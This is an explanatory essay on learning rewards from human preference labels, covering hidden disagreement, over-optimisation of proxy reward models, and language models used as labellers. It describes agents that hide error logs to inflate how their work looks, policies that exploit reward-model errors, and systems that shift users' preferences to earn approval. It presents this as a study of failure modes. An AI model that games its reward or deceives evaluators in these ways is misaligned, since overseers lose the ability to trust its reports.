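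Suppose 80% of users in this example are from richer families and find the information about the grant a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each. For the other 20% it is worth 20. On average, including it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 per user. But 80% of the labels are for leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores that option higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

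The reward model would learn the same thing if everyone slightly preferred to leave the information out and made mistakes 20% of the time. It can't distinguish disagreement from error in the usual data, because it is given the prompt and the answers but not who is choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*, which can include a labeller's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions.

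A single reward model still has to combine the groups' preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels and every pair compared equally often, the model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, on average. The same rule put B ahead of A in Xing's example.

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

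| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the reward model puts B first. This may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if C, which nobody ranks first, were removed from the options, A would win.

Labellers can also gain by lying. If the larger group claims to prefer C to B, then B wins only 40% of its comparisons and C wins 50%, so A comes first. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons applies this voting rule, even if no developer chose it or knows about it.

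Disagreement doesn't always distort the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks options by their average value if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option and are independent between options. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the grant matters enormously to one group, while the alternatives don't. In general, when comparisons have hidden context, no algorithm can always rank options by average value, even with unlimited labels. Borda count tends to give less weight to strong feelings than an average does. That hurts the poorer students, but it could help when a small group has extreme and dangerous wishes.

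*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much this can reduce a policy's average value to users. It defines a training method's *distortion* as the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces. If the best policy would be worth 6 to the average user and the trained one is worth 2, the distortion is 3. The paper assumes that people make fewer errors when a difference matters more to them, which allows much better guarantees than assuming that everyone always picks the option they prefer.

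### Keeping the disagreement in view

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. A large spread indicates that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer. More labels don't make it disappear, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

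The researchers tested this on a dataset with a known source of disagreement. In half of its comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction people had followed. When the model gave each answer a mean score and a spread, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. They explained only 53% when the two were combined, so the method detected the conflict without information about the instructions.

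They then used the spread to deal with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Suppose a safe refusal has a mean score of 1 and a spread of 0.5, while a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1.5 because it is helpful but dangerous. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal wins if we compare the scores that each has only a 1% chance of falling below, which are about −0.2 for the refusal and about −2 for the harmful answer.

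An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13% with the cautious score. It also matched people's judgments of helpfulness on 66% of harmless prompts, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreak prompts depended on the cautious score, since the same model scored harmful answers higher 32% of the time when it used average scores. These tests measured the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

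Caution, which means penalising answers that some people might strongly dislike, would not necessarily help the students who need the Pell Grant, because an 80–20 split doesn't show how much the answer matters to the 20%. A developer can use the method to detect a disagreement, but still has to find out what it is about and decide how to resolve it.

One option is to give more weight to the people most affected. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests this for judgments about harm, because it is fairer and because those people often know more about the harm. If most labellers miss an insult that its target would recognise, counting every vote equally would teach the model that the insult is acceptable. But developers should first check that the disagreement is real. If people disagree only because they understand "harmful" differently, Ghafouri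 and colleagues recommend fixing the question instead.

### Rewarding what looks good

Labellers who agree and know what they want can still be wrong about what happened, as they were with the robot hand that blocked the camera. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what the labellers couldn't see.

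In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues model a labeller who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares clips by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary training treats the labels as judgments of what really happened. With unlimited labels, it therefore produces the policy that looks best to the labeller, as long as the same events always look the same.

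Their main example is an agent that installs software while a labeller reads the log. The agent can install normally, skip the installation, or install with error messages hidden. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. A visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and doing nothing 0. Half of all installations fail. Installing normally is then worth (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2.

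If the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, an empty log looks worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, much better than a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (10 − 0.6)/2 = 4.7, and training favours it. If the labeller thinks the chance is 90%, an empty log looks worth −5.4, so hiding errors appears to be worth only 2.3 and training favours installing normally.

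Suspicion solves the problem here, but it can cause a different one. In another example, the normal log stays empty when an installation succeeds. A suspicious labeller assumes the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the labeller would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

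Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour *deceptive inflation*, which makes the labeller overestimate the agent's results by more and makes the agent look better. They call the second *overjustification*, which makes the labeller underestimate the results by less but makes the results themselves worse. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must do at least one of these things. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone if it learns from labels that reward appearances. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same labels.

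For language models, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators see only part of what a model did or have little time to check it. They expect the problem to grow as models do more of their work out of the user's sight. For example, a user who rates an assistant's summary of several websites may never have seen the websites. Showing people everything isn't enough, since few will read a log with thousands of lines.

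### Correcting for what the labeller couldn't see

A learner that is given the labeller's beliefs can take them into account. In the software example, it would treat a good label for an empty log as evidence only that the labeller thought nothing had gone wrong. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four versions of their examples, using a simulated labeller whose beliefs they knew exactly. Training with the correction found the best policy in three of the four, while ordinary training found it in none.

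This correction is not enough in the fourth case. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the labels determine only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely the labeller thinks each is. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for succeeding with errors hidden can therefore fit every label. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is best. It also existed in one of the three cases where the correction worked, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

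In practice, nobody knows exactly what a labeller believes. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, provided the labels would determine the values if we knew the beliefs exactly. But people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

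They also mention two ways to give labellers more information. Developers could pay for a complete inspection of some cases and use quick judgments for the rest. Or labellers could question the agent about what it did, but this would require a reliable way to find out what the agent knows. A simulated oracle needs none of these corrections, so experiments that use one can't test whether the corrections work.

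### Are preferences the right target?

A more basic objection is that an agent shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences, even if it could learn them perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so it is a mistake to treat preferences as fundamental. A preference shows that someone ranks one answer above another, but not why. If a labeller chooses an answer that is both honest and polite, the label doesn't show which quality to favour when the honest answer is rude.

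People may also be unable to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a richer country with no political freedom. Someone may think that neither choice is better, but that they aren't equally good either. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

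*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that behaviour rarely reveals which choices are hard in this way. People may hesitate or choose differently on different days because the options are equally good, because they are unsure which is better, or because the options can't be compared. Philosophers sometimes distinguish equal options from incomparable ones by slightly improving one option. An extra $100 should settle a choice between two equally good jobs, but it probably won't settle whether to leave a democracy. Datasets of ordinary comparisons seldom include such a test.

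Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People can get used to oppression or develop an addiction, and an agent that satisfies their current wishes may make things worse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system could therefore earn approval by changing what its users want. If the only measure of success is whether users get what they say they want, changing their wants looks the same as serving them well.

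Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and it might refuse a request to harm somebody else. But *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that these standards can also conflict with no way to rank them. An assistant may have to choose between being completely honest and being kind, and its role may not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

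*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) raises the objection again. It criticises developers for using preferences in place of values and for assuming that behaviour reveals what people value. It also quotes the philosopher Marcus Arvan's much stronger claim that alignment is not a solvable engineering problem.

Defenders of comparisons can reply that they treat each label as imperfect evidence of something else, such as what a person would think after careful consideration, and don't treat preferences themselves as the goal. Xing's model works this way, and Ghafouri and colleagues want to improve preference data rather than abandon it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this reply. They note that developers usually ask labellers which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they personally prefer, so the labels are already evidence about a standard.

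The reply is convincing for narrow tasks. When people compare attempts at a backflip, their labels are evidence of what a good backflip looks like, and it hardly matters whether they want to see one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a learned reward can suit limited tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

It is less convincing for an assistant that someone uses for years. If the person's wishes change because they learn new facts, their later choices may be better evidence of what they valued all along. But if they come to want a different kind of life, there may be no fixed set of values behind both the earlier and later choices. Collecting more labels would record the change, but we still wouldn't know which wishes the assistant should serve.

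Treating labels as evidence also means deciding what they are evidence of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The same people might say no if asked whether a model should write them, because they would then consider the law and the writers' interests. Both answers could be sincere and stable, but a reward model trained on what people would enjoy would not be a good guide to what they think a model should do.

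## Can a trained model stand in for the human labeller?

A simulated oracle needs a programmed reward, but most tasks that people give language models don't have one. Researchers who want cheap labels for these tasks therefore often use a trained model as the labeller. It may be a *gold reward model*, whose scores the experimenters treat as correct, or a general language model that they ask to respond as a person would.

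### A gold reward model and its copies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model to measure what happens when a policy trains too hard on a learned reward. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fitted to human comparisons. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 model that had already learned to imitate human-written answers produced pairs of answers to the same prompts.
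2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and a program marked the one with the higher score as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. They fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to these labels. The paper calls the smaller models *proxies*.
4. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

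The policy never trained on the gold score. Measuring the same thing with human labellers would have taken a great many labels, because the differences are small and the researchers needed measurements at many points. A gold model can score every answer at every stage.

Gao and colleagues optimised for the proxy score in two ways. One was *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores. In both cases the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

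One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge" out of 10 answers, but one about a tornado out of 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### The two curves

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy π had moved from the starting policy π₀. They used the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives. If every answer the policy now gives is ten times as likely as it was, the divergence is log 10 = 2.3. The curves are simplest in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n selection, the curve is

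R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy's average is 0 and measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The number α describes how much the gold score gains from optimisation at first, and β describes how quickly the losses build up. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons it learned from.

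The first curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not measured ones, the peak is at d = 2, with a gold score of 1. Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many answers it takes to reach the peak.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
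|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers would therefore be about as good as choosing from six. A researcher who saw only the proxy's score would not notice the problem, because that score never falls as the number of answers grows.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score at that peak is βd. The formula can't be right close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare the two methods.

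The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fitted when they collected results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies did better, with a higher peak and a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but it reached its peak at almost the same divergence, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

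In these experiments, the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better policy for the same amount of divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

Researchers still use the design with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new curve that accounts for how much comparison data the proxy learned from, and it fitted their results with an R² of 97% to 99%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and it also affects DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

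### Why perfect labels aren't enough

Ibarz and colleagues had already seen the same failure with a simulated oracle in their Atari experiments, when new agents learned to exploit frozen reward models. This happened in three of the nine games, even though the researchers had picked each reward model from the best of several runs. The new agents didn't do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward models were still learning, even though they didn't have to wait for their reward models to improve. The published curves show only one run for each of the three failures.

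The oracle and the gold model each made no labelling mistakes by its own standard, so careless or confused labelling can't explain these failures. A learned reward can therefore be unsafe to optimise even when the labels are perfect.

One possible cause is noise in the reward model. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold score plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues show that the share of the predicted improvement that is real equals

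Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)),

where Var stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real. But the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, just more slowly, so this kind of noise can't explain why it eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. This does little harm until the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the data.

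A reward model can be accurate on the data and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose one answer in every thousand is dreadful, and the model gives these answers its highest score but ranks all the others perfectly. It will be right on about 99.8% of random pairs. If we use it to choose the best of 10 answers, it will choose a dreadful one only 1% of the time, but this rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and nearly 100% with 10,000. The errors barely affect average accuracy because they are rare, but optimisation finds them because it searches for the highest score.

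Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found something similar in practice. They measured how often a proxy agreed with its gold model on pairs of answers that a policy wrote during training. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only word choices that the proxy's training data made plausible, and on 58.1% when an answer included any other word choice. Such answers became more common as training went on, so the proxy became less reliable.

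A reward model's test accuracy is a poor guide to how good the policy trained on it will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two, with similarly accurate reward models leading to policies of different quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats the distinction between accuracy and policy performance as well established.

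Fresh labels should help, as they did in the Atari games. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate by how much. Suppose training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and α and β stay the same throughout. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together the k rounds give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k. Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and each further gain of that size takes four times as many rounds, so the next requires 16. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail at some point because the rounds can't become arbitrarily short.

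### Repairs

A policy can exploit one reward model's errors more easily than errors that several models share. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same gold labels, with different random starting points, and tried three ways of combining their scores. Suppose the five models give answer A scores of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give answer B a score of 1.3. Averaging favours A, by 1.4 to 1.3, only because one model scored it highly. The other two rules are more cautious and favour B. Taking the lowest score gives 1 for A and 1.3 for B, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 1.08 for A and 1.3 for B.

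Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation with best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or about 75% higher when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. Averaging, which Christiano and colleagues had used with their three reward models, did lead to over-optimisation when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

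Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning only when it is large. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement between two proxy reward models with the gold score. The correlation was near zero (−0.05) for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers designed to provoke disagreement. Penalising every small disagreement may therefore mostly add noise.

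The researchers trained a second policy to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. They paired about 1,000 of these with ordinary answers, labelled the ordinary answer as better in each pair, and retrained the reward model with these comparisons added. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A policy could then train for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the reward model.

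Dai and colleagues instead penalised the policy for word choices that the reward model's training data doesn't support. This keeps the policy where the reward model is most reliable, but it also rules out good answers that are unlike anything in the data.

All these repairs make the reward model reflect its labels more accurately, but they can't correct the labels. If the labeller consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, five reward models trained on those labels will probably all score confident answers higher, and their agreement will make the scores seem more reliable than they are.

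### What carries over to people?

Like a person's judgments, the gold model's are too complicated for a smaller model to copy exactly. Coste and colleagues give this as the reason for choosing a gold model much larger than the proxies. If imperfect copying is enough to cause over-optimisation, human labels should cause it too. Coste and colleagues say that many papers on training with human feedback contain anecdotal evidence of over-optimisation, although Gao's was the only systematic study at the time.

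The size and position of the peak may be quite different with human labellers, because the gold model is only a rough approximation of what people want. The best of 30,000 answers to the riddle described a pothole as a weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave the sponge answer. The experiment therefore counted the extra optimisation as an improvement, though most people would surely say it made the answer worse.

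Bukharin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that gold models have exploitable errors. The gold model in their synthetic experiments was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, one of the best reward models available. In a separate experiment, they attacked this model and two other leading ones, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. All three gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Such a model can still serve as the standard in an experiment, but a policy that earns a high score from it may not produce answers that people like.

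A gold model and its proxies may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for all their models, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Suppose both the gold model and the proxy overrate long answers. As the policy's answers get longer, both scores rise, even though a person would see the extra length as padding. The gold score then peaks later than a person's ratings would, which makes optimisation look safer than it is. Optimisation could also look more dangerous than it is, if the gold model marks answers down for oddities that people wouldn't mind.

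The setting also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this gap a second source of over-optimisation, and its omission the main limitation of their work. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. They also did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

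Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to make the setting more realistic, because people typically agree with each other on only 60–75% of comparisons. Like the random flips in *B-Pref*, this method has the weakness of treating every disagreement as a mistake.

Tests outside the synthetic setting still need someone to decide whether an answer is good. Bukharin and colleagues used people and two language models, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, to judge their attacks on the three leading reward models. The human judgments matter most here, because a language model may catch a real error in another language model but will miss any error they share.

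### Language models as simulated users

Instead of fitting a gold reward model, researchers can ask a general language model to judge. AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit that Dubois and colleagues released in 2023, helped establish this practice, and Bukharin and colleagues cite it as the precedent for using a language model to approximate human judgment. AlpacaFarm also included human comparisons and a reward model fitted to them, and Coste and colleagues used that reward model as their gold model.

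Language models now also play the user in whole conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic these simulated users are, using a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests about flights and online orders. The study compared 31 simulators with 451 real people playing the customer, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

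| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Overall similarity to people, out of 100 | 92.7 | At most 76.0 |

The last row averages six measures of how users write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the agent. The 92.7 comes from comparing groups of people with each other.

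Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. They gave all the relevant details at once and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes, while real customers left things out and complained. An agent trained with these simulators could learn to handle people who are unusually clear and patient.

The simulators also gave generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations much higher than the human participants did for human-likeness, and higher for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower for task completion. A simulated oracle with random errors can't reproduce this pattern, because the bias has a direction and differs between questions.

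A programmed check was no better at matching human judgements. The benchmark gives the agent a reward of 1 if the final database is exactly right and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Known faults in the benchmark may explain some of this disagreement. The participants were also playing assigned roles, so even they may behave differently from customers with real money at stake.

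More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhou and colleagues also used what they had learned to rewrite one simulator's instructions so that it would behave more like a person. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training a simulator on real conversations may work better than changing its prompt. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) simulated people who use a conversational search engine. Real users wrote an average of 12.8 words per message, while a prompted language model wrote 37.5. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and it scored at least 0.85 against every prompt they tried, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. They then fine-tuned a small model on real users' messages and kept training it on whichever of its own messages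 seemed most human. The classifier's score fell to 0.45, and people who read whole dialogues couldn't tell the difference either.

Fine-tuning also made the simulator more useful for testing. When real users' searches found little, the simulator that was only prompted made the search engine look much better than it was. The prompted simulator found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users had found none. The fine-tuned simulator had no detectable bias of this kind.

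The result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of task and only 82 held-out turns. Fine-tuning the model also required real messages. The model can reproduce how people search, but that doesn't show it could predict their judgment on a question nobody had asked them.

### Agreement with experts

Developers would most like to replace human labellers where judgment is scarce and expensive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can replace them in AI safety research by asking the models which of two proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them.

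Before any discussion, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and the team kept only high-confidence judgments. Some initial disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of them. The estimate is rough because the two proposals in a pair often had no other reader in common, so the team had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

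The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. But the gap between most of the models and the researchers is probably real.

Baig and colleagues found two systematic errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, this seemed to drive 42% of the models' judgments. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

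A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did score higher with more reasoning, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. If ten minutes is too short to form a considered opinion, the labels record the researchers' first impressions, and a model that matched the labels perfectly would have learned those impressions.

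### Studying the method and supplying the values

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, but this does no harm in Gao's experiment because the researchers stipulated that its scores were correct. They then asked whether a policy trained on a copy of the model would keep improving by those scores. The labeller therefore has to be consistent and hard to copy, but its judgments don't have to be good. If a developer used the same model's labels to train a chatbot for the public, ranking the pothole above the sponge would become part of the chatbot's goal.

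Language models can still be reasonable labellers for a product. They don't get tired, and they can apply a written standard to far more answers than people could read. If the standard says that a summary must not contain claims absent from the original, a model that checks every sentence may be more accurate than a contractor in a hurry. In that case, people have already decided what makes a summary good, and the model only has to apply their standard. The model has to decide more for itself when it is told only to pick the better answer, or when, as with the research proposals, experts can't fully explain what they are looking for.

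Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people and reporting whether the conclusions hold. When a model supplies training labels, people also need to judge answers from the trained policy. Training will favour whatever answers the labelling model overrates, and these may be almost absent from an ordinary sample. Even 95% agreement with people on ordinary comparisons would therefore not show that the model can replace them.
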